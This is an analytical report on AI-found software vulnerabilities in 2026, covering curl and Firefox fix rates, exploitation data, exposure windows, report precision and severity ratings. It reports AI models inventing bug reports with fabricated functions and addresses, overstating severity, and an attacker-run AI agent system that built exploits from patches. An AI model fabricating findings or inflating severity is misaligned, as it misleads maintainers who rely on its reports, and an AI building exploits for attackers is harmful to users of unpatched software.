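Counting all confirmed vulnerabilities, whoever found them, avoids some of these problems. The figures below come from curl's release notes and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

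| curl release, 2026 | Weeks since previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0, April | 7 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 8.21.0, June | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 8.22.0, September | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 8.23.0, planned for 14 October | 6 | 22 | 3.7 |

September's low figure is misleading because curl accepted no reports in July, and some that would have come then probably arrived later. Combining the releases in pairs reduces this effect. Curl fixed 1.7 vulnerabilities a week in the first two releases and 1.9 in the last two, so there was no decline. The year's total has also exceeded Stenberg's forecasts. In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in May he raised that to at least 60. The project had confirmed 81 by November, compared with 24 in 2016, its previous record year.

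The severity of recent findings also supports the optimists. In October Stenberg observed that new findings tended to be less serious, and many now depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Curl rated all five vulnerabilities it confirmed from November's scan as low severity. However, the project published nothing above medium severity between October 2023 and May 2026, so its flaws were already mild before the surge, and October's release then included a high-severity one. The project has also begun to treat the most far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs, so future vulnerability counts will be lower than they would have been for the same code under the old practice.

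In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) suggests bug age as a test, reasoning that if tools can find nearly everything, they should soon be finding only recently introduced flaws. In 2025 the typical curl vulnerability had been in the code for six or seven years when reported, and the average was about eight (Stenberg, 2025, *more views on curl vulnerabilities*). The figures for May 2026 were almost the same, with a median of seven years and an average of eight (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026*).

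This test is slow to react, though, because Stenberg looks for a fall in the average age of all the vulnerabilities in curl's collection, which numbered 188 in April. Twenty more with an age of zero would only lower that average from 8 years to 7.2. The ages of each year's new finds would show a change sooner. Even those could be misleading, because if AI reviewers catch new flaws before release, the flaws left to find would be mostly old.

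Stenberg also expects the number of ordinary bug fixes to fall once the tools have found most problems. Curl merged 5.8 fixes a day in the release cycle that ended in April, 4.7 in the next and 4.3 in the one after, which included the July break. Over about three weeks in the autumn, it merged roughly nine a day. In April he concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, though he admitted that one project is weak evidence. The later figures give little reason to change that conclusion. He expects the load of reports to increase further before the wave "probably slows down".

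### Stronger models and new code

Firefox has also been searched repeatedly. Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes, Mythos Preview to 271 in one release, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The jump from 22 to 271 is the clearest support for the objection that each stronger model finds old bugs that earlier ones could not. But some of the increase came from a much larger search and from Mozilla's new harness, which had found many new flaws even with Opus 4.6. About two-thirds of the bugs were high-severity in both the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview campaigns, so the later campaign was not just finding minor bugs that the earlier one had left.

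The drop from 271 to 81 might be a sign of depletion, or OpenAI may have searched less. Either way, Mozilla has not run out of bugs to fix. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 security fixes in one October release, although its claim that OpenAI's tools found them all is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own total of 81. Chrome fixed a record 429 flaws in June, according to 何. Totals like these rise with the amount of searching, so they are a poor measure of how many bugs remain, and the overlap between independent searchers' finds is a better one.

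A finite stock of old bugs can still keep developers busy for years if each new model finds bugs that earlier ones missed. Stenberg describes the ways of combining curl's many options as almost infinite. The code contains a finite number of mistakes, but the number of possible reports about them depends on how unlikely a situation the project is willing to count.

New code is the more lasting problem. Stenberg points out that curl's developers keep adding features and that any bug fix can introduce a new flaw. Rewriting old code in a safer language would remove some flaws, but it takes a lot of work and can introduce others. Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of Firefox code.

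In May, Mozilla planned to have its agents check each patch for flaws as developers add it to Firefox, and curl already uses both AI and human reviewers for proposed changes. In Faghani's terms, catching flaws at this stage reduces *η*. Over the long run, only a lower *η* or a higher *χ* reduces the flow of newly found flaws. Anthropic likewise expects its models to let developers catch bugs before release.

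AI-written code could push *η* the other way. Mozilla's claim that it can find every defect depends on people designing Firefox in separate parts that they can understand. In a footnote to the same post, Mozilla warns that heavier use of AI in development could produce programs too complicated for people to follow, with bugs that grow more complex at least as fast as bug-finding tools improve. Curl's records could eventually show which effect is stronger, because the project traces each vulnerability to the release that introduced it. But curl's vulnerabilities have typically taken seven years to be found, so the count for code written in 2026 will be incomplete until well into the 2030s unless AI shortens that delay.

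## The case that bug counts say little about danger

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. In all of 2025, Google's threat researchers tracked eight zero-days that attackers had used against browsers of any make, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero‑Day Attacks on Enterprise Software Reach Record High, Google Warns*. People who think bug counts are a poor measure of danger point to gaps like this one. If attackers use only a tiny share of the flaws in software, neither a long backlog nor a large stock of undiscovered bugs necessarily means much danger. On this view, defenders should track which flaws attackers exploit and how many systems are still vulnerable to those flaws.

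### Why attackers pass over most flaws

Many flaws are hard to turn into a working attack. Pesoli and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2026 in which Anthropic tried several hundred times to build Firefox exploits with Claude. Two worked, but they were crude and ran only in a test environment with some security features removed. This part of the argument is weakening quickly, though. According to daily.dev, Mythos Preview succeeded about 72% of the time on exploits it had not seen before.

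Attackers can also get in without finding a new flaw. Someone trying to tamper with a package registry, a site from which developers download shared code, could spend months looking for a flaw in its servers and find nothing usable. Buying a stolen password, tricking a maintainer or recruiting an insider may be cheaper and more reliable. The incident data that Pesoli and colleagues cite are consistent with this. In Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches, attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20% of cases and by abusing passwords or other credentials in 22%. In the security firm Mandiant's own investigations, the share for vulnerabilities was higher, at 33%. Even in Mandiant's data, most attacks didn't necessarily depend on a new flaw, because known flaws on unpatched machines often work just as well.

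But if AI makes exploits cheaper, the same reasoning predicts that attackers will use more of them. Verizon's 2026 review found that exploiting vulnerabilities had become the most common way into the systems breached in 2025, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. Google Cloud found that attackers on cloud services also prefer exploits (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds*). Substitution explains why the number of flaws is a poor guide to the number of attacks, but it doesn't imply that attacks will stay rare.

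Counting only severe flaws helps less than it might seem, partly because raters disagree about severity. In September, Garrity compared ratings in Anthropic's ledger and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers had given only 51.3% of the same findings those ratings. Even an accurate rating doesn't account for which machine has the flaw. *VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker moving through a company network while a defender with a limited budget patched it. The simulation used real CVE records and an attacker modelled on two known hacking groups. Policies that considered how important each machine was did better than patching in order of severity score. The paper also cites ransomware gangs that have repeatedly exploited flaws rated medium or low.

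### VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) checks whether attackers favour flaws that AI helped to find, using VulnCheck's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Garrity combined the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of AI-assisted discoveries with his own list of CVE records credited to Anthropic. Of the 1,061 flaws on the two lists, 14 (1.3%) were in the catalogue. For software in general, the number of flaws added to the catalogue in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number of CVE records published in that period. Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to attract attackers. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in November he was still finding that attackers had exploited almost none of the published flaws credited to Anthropic.

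The evidence of exploitation is fairly broad. In those six months, 79 sources were each the first to report an attack on at least one of the 495 newly exploited flaws. VulnCheck also puts real vulnerable machines online as decoys to see who attacks them. The decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws and on four of the 14 that AI had helped to find.

The evidence that AI found a particular flaw is weaker. CVE records have no standard label for AI-found flaws, so Garrity had to rely on their credits and on Berkeley's list. In one early count, only 40 of the 75 records that mentioned Anthropic credited its researchers. Public data also leave out many AI-found flaws because cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting a CVE record, according to Google researchers cited in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Nobody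 knows whether attackers exploit the missing flaws more or less often than the listed ones.

Garrity also found that the median time from a flaw's CVE record to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The counts behind these medians come from the PDF edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
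|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| All newly exploited flaws | 884 | 495 |

The median covers only flaws that attackers have exploited, so it doesn't mean that a typical flaw has 80 safe days. It can also fall without attackers getting faster, because a larger supply of new flaws lowers the typical age of the ones they pick. The number of CVE records published was 45% higher than in the previous six months. The second row is the clearest sign that attackers are getting faster. In six months, they started on 75 flaws between one day and a month after publication, almost as many as in all of 2025.

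### What the low exploitation rate leaves out

The 1.3% and 1.4% figures are close partly because they are defined differently. The general figure includes attacks on flaws that had been public for more than a year, which is probably longer than most AI-found flaws have been public. Without those attacks, it drops to about 1.0%. By that comparison, attackers exploited AI-found flaws slightly more often than others of similar age, but 14 cases are too few to establish a difference, since chance alone could produce a rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

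The count of 14 will also grow. Nearly a third of the flaws that attackers first exploited in early 2026 had been public for over a year, so attackers may exploit many of the 1,061 later. Garrity himself says it is too early to know whether exploitation will eventually rise with the number of published flaws.

Some exploitation also goes unseen. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had listed in its catalogue of exploited flaws only 12 of the 61 that VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on. Google's researchers found that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws published between January and August 2026, a sixth of VulnCheck's general rate, partly because Google's percentage leaves out older flaws. Even among new flaws, though, VulnCheck found about 200 that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, while Google counted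 141 in eight months. Skilled attackers with few targets are especially hard to detect. Google thinks the low number of browser zero-days may partly reflect attackers hiding their work better, along with safer browsers.

Unpublished flaws are the biggest omission. VulnCheck can match an attack to an AI-found flaw only if there is a public record of who found the flaw, and projects often publish that record together with the fix. The 1,061 flaws are therefore a poor sample of the backlog, which consists of flaws without fixes. About 95% of the findings Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers by May had no public advisory, according to Tuskira's analysis in Help Net Security. The danger from these depends mainly on whether attackers find them independently, which is hard to estimate from the exploitation rate of published flaws.

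The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can be low even as the number they exploit rises. Publishing many harmless flaws lowers that share but doesn't protect anyone from attacks on the others. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the number of CVE records published each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited about 18 newly published flaws a month over that period, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, so exploited flaws that already had patches rose from about 2.5 to 7. Google warns that numbers this small can swing with a single hacking campaign or a large batch of disclosures.

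Google's data also give some reason to expect AI-found flaws to be useful to attackers. Half of the AI-found flaws it identified let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium risk, compared with 28% of the others, but it rated only about 3% of each group high risk. It thinks the difference is mostly because researchers tend to search important infrastructure first.

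### The exposure window

Whether a flaw endangers a particular system depends on whether the fix or the attack arrives first. The exposure window is the time when an attacker has a reliable exploit and the system still lacks the fix:

*W* = max(0, *D* − *E*).

Here *D* is the number of days from a flaw's publication until the fix is on the system, and *E* is the number of days until a reliable exploit exists. If the fix arrives first, the window is zero. If attackers had an exploit before publication, *E* is negative and the window is longer than *D*.

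Suppose a company installs fixes after 40 days and attackers need 30 days to build an exploit. The company is exposed for 10 days. It then halves its installation time to 20 days, which would have eliminated the exposure if attackers still needed 30. But attackers now use AI and need only 10 days, so the company is still exposed for 10. If they need only two, it is exposed for 18 days, longer than before it sped up.

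The exposure window has to be calculated for each flaw on each system before averaging. If a company installs the fixes for two flaws after 20 days, and exploits appear after 5 days for one and 65 for the other, it is exposed to the first flaw for 15 days. Subtracting averages hides this exposure because the average exploit takes 35 days to appear. VulnCheck's 80-day median can mislead in the same way. It is much longer than many companies take to patch, but attackers exploited 39% of the flaws in the 2026 column within a month of publication. The first evidence of an attack may also come well after the exploit was ready.

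Individual cases show how short *E* can be. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw a group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its publication. Five more groups were exploiting it by the seventh day. Several groups were using React2Shell, a flaw published in December 2025, within 48 hours. A cloud provider detected an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell four days before the official patch came out.

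A patch can help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google found a server running a set of AI agents, called exploit_agent, that automatically examined software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed and built exploits for them. Google's researchers suspect that tools like this are behind much of the growth in attacks on flaws that already have patches. If so, fixing bugs faster, or even clearing the whole backlog, could temporarily put users who are slow to install patches in more danger.

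Attackers don't need many new flaws while so many systems lack patches for the old ones, which may also explain why zero-day attacks have risen so little. This is simpler than either explanation that Steve Povolny, a security researcher at the firm Exabeam, offered ITPro: AI models are not yet good enough at finding important new flaws, or attackers are finding them and keeping quiet. He favoured the first, but the 180 high-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150 make that hard to accept.

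### How long installation takes

Verizon's 2026 report has the best recent measurement of how long organisations take to finish installing a patch. The median was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to The Costa Rica News. An organisation that took 43 days to patch the BeyondTrust flaw would have been open to attack for at least 39 of them. In a recent directive, CISA recommends patching especially dangerous flaws in as little as three days, for instance because attackers are already using them.

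The 43 days are a median, so half of the organisations took longer. A figure like this can also leave out those that never finished, just as average repair times leave out unrepaired bugs. Verizon studies organisations, whose staff can schedule updates, so its figure can't be used to estimate how long a flaw stays in a television or a home router.

Tuskira's estimate of three to five months is longer partly because it starts earlier, when the finder privately reports the flaw to the maintainer. The estimate also comes from a security vendor's model, while Verizon measured what organisations did. The two are compatible, since Verizon's 43 days is close to the upper end of the testing time that Tuskira assumes. But Verizon's figure does not test the earlier steps in the model, such as the time advisory databases and commercial scanners take to register a new fix.

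Organisations have good reasons not to install every patch at once. A patch for a memory error can change a program's timing, and a stricter check on input can reject data the program used to accept. Updating one package may also force changes to several others. Testing takes longer for cryptographic software and for equipment in regulated industries. An AI system that writes patches faster won't shorten these delays unless it can also show that the patched program still works.

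### Measuring exposure

Exposure in system-days, the number of exposed systems multiplied by the days each one is exposed, is a better measure of danger than the number of flaws. Suppose attackers can reach 1,000 systems and a reliable exploit appears on day 5. If 900 systems get the fix on day 3 and the other 100 on day 65, the total exposure is 100 × 60 = 6,000 system-days. If all 1,000 get it on day 10, the total is 5,000. The median installation time is three days in the first case and ten in the second, so the median makes the more dangerous case look better. A target of reaching 90% of users quickly would do the same.

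The count should include only systems that an attacker could reach. Tuskira gives the example of a critical flaw in the web server nginx at a company with 1,200 copies of it. Some copies lack the faulty component, others have the feature turned off, and many aren't reachable from the internet. Only three are open to anyone and have no firewall that might block the attack. Fixing those three on the first day removes most of the danger, even though 1,197 copies still await a patch.

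System-days measure the opportunity for attack, not the harm done. In Della Penna and colleagues' simulation, an attacker who has secured a permanent foothold keeps access even after the defender patches the machine. A single day of exposure can therefore be enough for a lasting break-in, so measuring danger requires counting attacks as well as exposed systems.

It also matters how many exploited flaws were already in someone's backlog. For users, VulnCheck's figures give a rough upper estimate. Attackers first exploited 379 of the 495 flaws (77%) after the CVE record appeared, up from 71% in 2025. Users could have known about those flaws before the first known attack, and many could have had a patch. This is an upper estimate because some records appear before a fix does, and some attacks begin before anyone notices them.

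For maintainers, the equivalent figure would be the share of exploited flaws that someone had already reported to them privately. No public count exists, although the dated hashes in Anthropic's ledger would make one possible for its own findings once their details are published. If the share were high, attackers would be getting in through flaws that maintainers already knew about, and money would be better spent on repairs than on more searching. If it were low, the backlog would be less urgent than its size suggests, and defenders would have more reason to keep looking for the flaws that attackers find first.

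## How many reported findings are real

How serious a backlog is depends on how many of its findings are real, and published figures for that share differ widely. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed from Anthropic's models. Curl's maintainers accepted 11% of a batch they received from Anthropic's scanner in November 2026. Both figures can be right because people use "real" to mean different things.

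### Five standards for a real finding

| Standard | A finding meets it if | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | someone else can repeat the test and see the same behaviour | a crash in a function that does not exist |
| Defect | the behaviour is a mistake | a side effect that the documentation describes |
| Vulnerability | an attacker gains something that the project's threat model rules out | a bug that only an administrator can trigger |
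| New | nobody has reported or fixed it before | a flaw that the maintainers patched last month |
| Worth fixing | the maintainers decide to change the code | a flaw in code that programs almost never reach |

Precision under each standard is the number of findings that meet it and every standard above it in the table, divided by the number of findings checked, so it can only fall or stay level moving down the table. Real findings don't always meet the standards in this order. Maintainers also fix bugs that aren't security flaws, and an expert reading the code may recognise a flaw before anyone has a working test for it.

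People often disagree about whether a defect counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* and neighbouring posts describe a bug in how curl checks a website's certificate. Curl could accept the wrong certificate if the site's name began with a dot, as in ".example.com". The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so an attacker would mostly need access to the victim's local network or machine. The curl project fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE record. The finder appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. MITRE asked the project for its reasons three times and sided with it in June 2026. Stenberg resists records for far-fetched cases because each record makes security teams around the world check and update their copies of curl, which has around 30 billion installations.

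In a Firefox campaign in early 2026, measured precision depended heavily on the standard used. Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code over two weeks, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 separate reports (Anthropic, 2026). Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. Pesoli and colleagues calculate a precision of 19.6%, or about five reports for every vulnerability. But Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes the other 90 as bugs too, so precision was 100% under the defect standard. Mozilla had already fixed most of those 90. Some were assertion failures, in which a program stops because a condition its developers assumed was true is false. Fuzzing often finds these, but Claude also found kinds of logic error that Mozilla's fuzzers had missed.

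Mozilla had also chosen to accept low precision. Anthropic's researchers checked the first bug by hand three times, and by the time they reported it, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might have no security consequences. Each report included a small test case, so Mozilla's engineers could reproduce the problem quickly.

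### Why 94% and 11% can both be right

By 2 November, six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009. The firms reproduce each problem and decide whether it is a real bug and how serious it is. This 94.2% confirmation rate is closest to the defect standard, because it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model. Anthropic says it counts this way because it learns the maintainers' opinion only after they have assessed the report, and it calls the rate just one proxy for impact.

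Curl's 45 findings arrived three days after that count, so the 94.2% doesn't include them. Stenberg reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities (11%) and classed 36 as plain bugs (80%). Three weren't bugs. The remaining finding described the problem backwards, and Claude's suggested change would have created the vulnerability. Under the defect standard, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) were real, which is close to the firms' figure, so most of the gap comes from the difference in definitions. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

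| Findings | Number checked | Real defects | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, reviewed by outside firms up to November 2026 | 6,376 | 94% | not given |
| Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 112 | 100% | 20% |
| curl, Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 40% | 20% |
| curl, OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 91% | 11% |

The 40% for Mythos Preview is low partly because it covers only the five findings that the model labelled as vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw barely any false positives among the twenty or so other bugs in the same scan. The model recognised bugs well but was poor at judging which ones mattered for security. It "confirmed" the five vulnerabilities by rereading the source code, though running a test might not have ruled out the three false alarms, because they described real but documented behaviour.

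Other companies' tools have produced similar results. In June, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. A week later, the curl project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

Curl's stricter treatment of far-fetched cases explains a little more of the gap. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of its reports were plain bugs and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), so about a quarter of the real defects were vulnerabilities. At that ratio, the 41 defects in November's batch would have included about 11 vulnerabilities instead of five, still only 24% of the batch.

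Claude had also rated 44 of the 45 findings in the batch as low severity and one as medium, whereas Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings when it sends work to the outside firms. Low-severity findings are more likely to be plain bugs. The lack of an outside review made little difference, however, because a firm using Anthropic's definition could have removed the four findings that weren't defects but would have counted the 36 plain bugs as true positives. Curl's result is also weak evidence that most of the 3,225 unreviewed reports Anthropic has sent directly to maintainers describe real defects.

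Garrity challenged Anthropic's rate in September, when it stood at 91.4%. He doubted that so many findings were valid because Anthropic's public ledger had 247 entries marked withdrawn or duplicate but only 202 marked fixed. The number of fixes depends on how fast maintainers work, though, so it is a poor test of whether findings are real. A withdrawal isn't always a false alarm either, since according to Anthropic's glossary, an entry is also withdrawn if it repeats a known issue or if an edit gives it a new hash. Even if all 245 withdrawals had been false alarms, they would have been only 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries.

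Garrity makes a stronger point when he lists what maintainers ask about a report: whether the faulty code is reachable, whether someone has already found the flaw, and whether it lies within the project's security boundary. The 94.2% figure does not measure any of these. He found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so those findings were real but not new. A better figure would be the share that maintainers accepted as new vulnerabilities out of the 1,862 reports sent through the outside firms, but the dashboard's headline numbers do not include it.

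### Why precision falls on well-tested software

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many people in the industry thought the Mythos Preview scan found so little in curl because curl is unusually secure. That would explain a short list of findings, and it can also explain low precision, because precision depends on how many of the candidates are real to begin with.

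Suppose that 5% of 10,000 candidates are real. A filter catches 90% of the real ones and rejects 95% of the rest. It passes 450 of the 500 real candidates, but it also passes 475 of the 9,500 false ones, so only 49% of what it passes is real. As a formula,

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)),

where *b* is the share of candidates that are real (the base rate), *s* the share of real ones that the filter catches and *c* the share of false ones that it rejects. The table applies the same filter to 10,000 candidates at three base rates.

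| Candidates that are real | Real ones passed | False ones passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The same tool could therefore have a precision of 82% on a neglected project and only 15% on a well-tested one. Precision also falls over time if maintainers fix most of a project's old flaws. A fall in precision may then mean that fewer flaws remain, although tightening the definition of a vulnerability would also lower precision.

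A second filter helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Running the 925 candidates that passed at the 5% base rate through another filter of the same quality leaves 405 real ones and about 24 false ones, so more than nine in ten are real. But together the two filters discard 95 of the 500 real flaws. Two copies of one model reading the same code are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. Running the program is a more independent check, which is one reason Mozilla's harness could discard claims that nobody could reproduce.

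### From invented reports to unimportant ones

In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that curl had not received a single valid security report made with AI help, in a post that Willison (2025) copied to his blog. Some reports were invented, including one with debugging information for functions that don't exist and made-up memory addresses (Open Source Security, 2025). *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by early July, about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

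*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes slop from an ordinary false positive. A traditional scanner raises false alarms because its rules are too cautious, whereas a language model can write a fluent, well-organised report around a technical fact it made up. People who triage reports can therefore no longer treat clear writing as a sign of careful work. The survey cites one experiment in which models reported vulnerabilities in safe code, apparently because the prompt led them to expect some. In another, renaming a program's variables changed the models' verdicts even though the program did the same thing.

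Curl's experience changed later that year with Joshua Rogers's list of AI-assisted findings. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, quotes Stenberg calling them "truly awesome findings", though most were small bugs. By late December, reporters almost always used AI. Curl confirmed one of the nine reports it received in one week, and some of the others took a long time to disprove (Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*).

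In 2026 the confirmed share rose to 15–16%, about three times the mid-2025 figure. Well over half of the reports described real defects if plain bugs are counted too. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, says the reports curl rejected as vulnerabilities were often plain bugs or the result of unclear documentation. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, but curl had also stopped paying bounties, which gave people less reason to send guesses. Triage still wasn't easy, because a report about real but harmless behaviour can take hours to assess. AI tools also tend to find problems that no user has run into, which Stenberg thinks makes many of the reports less important.

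There has been at least one serious exception. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw she had found with OSS Scanner, some weeks before curl joined the service. It affects uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers over one connection. A malicious server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer. Curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer to memory that the program then releases. While closing down, curl can write data from the server into that memory and then treat part of it as the address of code to run. This lets the server run its own code on the victim's machine.

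Curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release up by two weeks. They rated it high severity, only the third such rating since 2021, according to Stenberg. He considers a successful attack unlikely and a crash more likely, because the upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the victim's memory has to be arranged in a particular way, and the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with.

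Adding this flaw to November's batch would raise precision only from 11% to 13%, though it matters more to users than the other 45 findings combined. Precision counts every accepted finding equally, so a tool that wastes a lot of maintainers' time may still be worth using if it occasionally finds a flaw like this. Precision also does not count the flaws a tool misses, such as those that other searchers found in curl soon after the Mythos Preview scan.

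### Severity inflation

Maintainers could cope with low precision more easily if they could use severity ratings to decide which reports to read first. In Garrity's September comparison, Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers must therefore have lowered at least 44% of Claude's high and critical ratings. Claude's "high or critical" label is also nearly useless for prioritizing reports because it applies to about nine in ten findings.

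Anthropic puts the findings that look most severe first, so this comparison favours those that Claude has overrated. But maintainers' ratings typically come from published advisories, so most plain bugs have no maintainer rating, and the comparison leaves out some of Claude's worst overestimates. Claude can also overrate minor problems. It rated nearly all of curl's 45 findings low, but the maintainers decided that 40 had no security severity at all.

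Garrity suspects that Anthropic used a generic prompt where an expert could have written a better one. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested how much prompts matter. Eight language models rated the severity of 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software, using up to four styles of prompt. The finder and vendor had already agreed on a severity score for each report under CVSS, a standard system that combines eight judgments about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account, into a number from 0 to 10.

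The best combination gave the right severity level 49.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for answering "medium" every time. Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. When the prompt included one worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Changing the prompt shifted the large models' accuracy by only about five percentage points, which counts against Garrity's explanation. However, the models were much older than Mythos Preview (GPT-4o was one of the best), so the exact error rates may not apply to Mythos Preview.

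Feng and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to three errors. The models score harm that "could" follow as if the report had demonstrated it. They treat severe damage as if it meant an attacker had crossed from one set of permissions into another, which CVSS scores separately. When information is missing, they score the worst case. One report showed only that a website let users change their email address without entering a password. A more recent model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. After the researchers rewrote the report to separate claims from observations, the same model scored it 4.2.

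Better models may not eliminate this bias. One plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high severity rating, but justifying a low one requires evidence that no worse route exists, which reports rarely contain. Human finders also have a financial reason to exaggerate severity, since bounties usually rise with it.

Some overrating is reasonable. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) found that every model it tested overrated the urgency of flaws more often than it underrated them, but considers underrating more dangerous because it can delay an urgent fix. Mozilla also overrates on purpose, to be cautious. This works for Mozilla because it has the staff to fix moderate and low-severity bugs as well, but a volunteer needs ratings that show which few flaws to fix first.

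### Valid reports closed by mistake

Organisations that receive too many reports are starting to let AI check them. HackenProof, a bug bounty platform, says that AI handles 70% of its submissions on its own. A maintainer who gets a bad report that the AI passed wastes some time and notices the error, but if the AI closes a good report, the flaw stays in the software and the maintainers may never find out. The share of good reports closed by mistake is seldom published, although it matters more for security than the share of bad reports passed.

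*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models pass invalid bug reports and reject valid ones. It used 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, of which the companies had accepted 8,542. On a test sample of about 2,000, GPT-5 passed 72% of the invalid reports and rejected 9% of the valid ones. DeepSeek caught more of the invalid reports but rejected 15% of the valid ones. GPT-5's overall accuracy was 82%, lower than the 86% it would have scored by passing every report, since 86% of them were valid.

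Bounty programmes usually receive far more invalid reports than this sample contained. About a quarter of HackerOne's submissions are valid. At GPT-5's error rates, 1,000 submissions would divide as follows:

| | Passed to a person | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 valid reports | 228 | 22 |
| 750 invalid reports | 544 | 206 |

People would read 772 reports instead of 1,000, but precision would rise only from 25% to 30%. The programme would also lose 22 real findings, about one in ten of the closed reports.

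A newer system with access to the code should do better. GPT-5 received only the text of each report, and some reports relied on screenshots or videos. It also had no information about which of a company's systems the bounty covered, so it accepted real problems that the company had rejected as out of scope. Zheng and colleagues found that models made more consistent decisions about one type of flaw when given a list of common reasons for rejection. Elastic's triage system is more recent and agrees with the company's engineers 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of the disagreements were valid reports that the system would have closed.

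Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical reports with different outcomes and found that companies tended to favour finders with better reputations. In April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for curl's next release, then decided it was "just a bug" (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*). Because curl has so few confirmed vulnerabilities, one such reversal can noticeably change the precision.

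The damage from wrongly closed reports depends on how many reports no person sees. If a platform left 700 of every 1,000 submissions to AI, a quarter of them were valid and the AI had GPT-5's error rate, it would wrongly close about 15 valid reports. A better AI might wrongly close far fewer. The platform can find out how many it loses only by having people recheck a random sample of the closed reports, because these mistakes don't appear among the reports that passed.

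## What a confirmed bug costs

Checking false reports costs money too, so low precision makes each confirmed vulnerability more expensive. Published costs per AI-found bug range from $11 to a few thousand dollars. Much of that variation comes from differences in which costs people count and what they divide them by.

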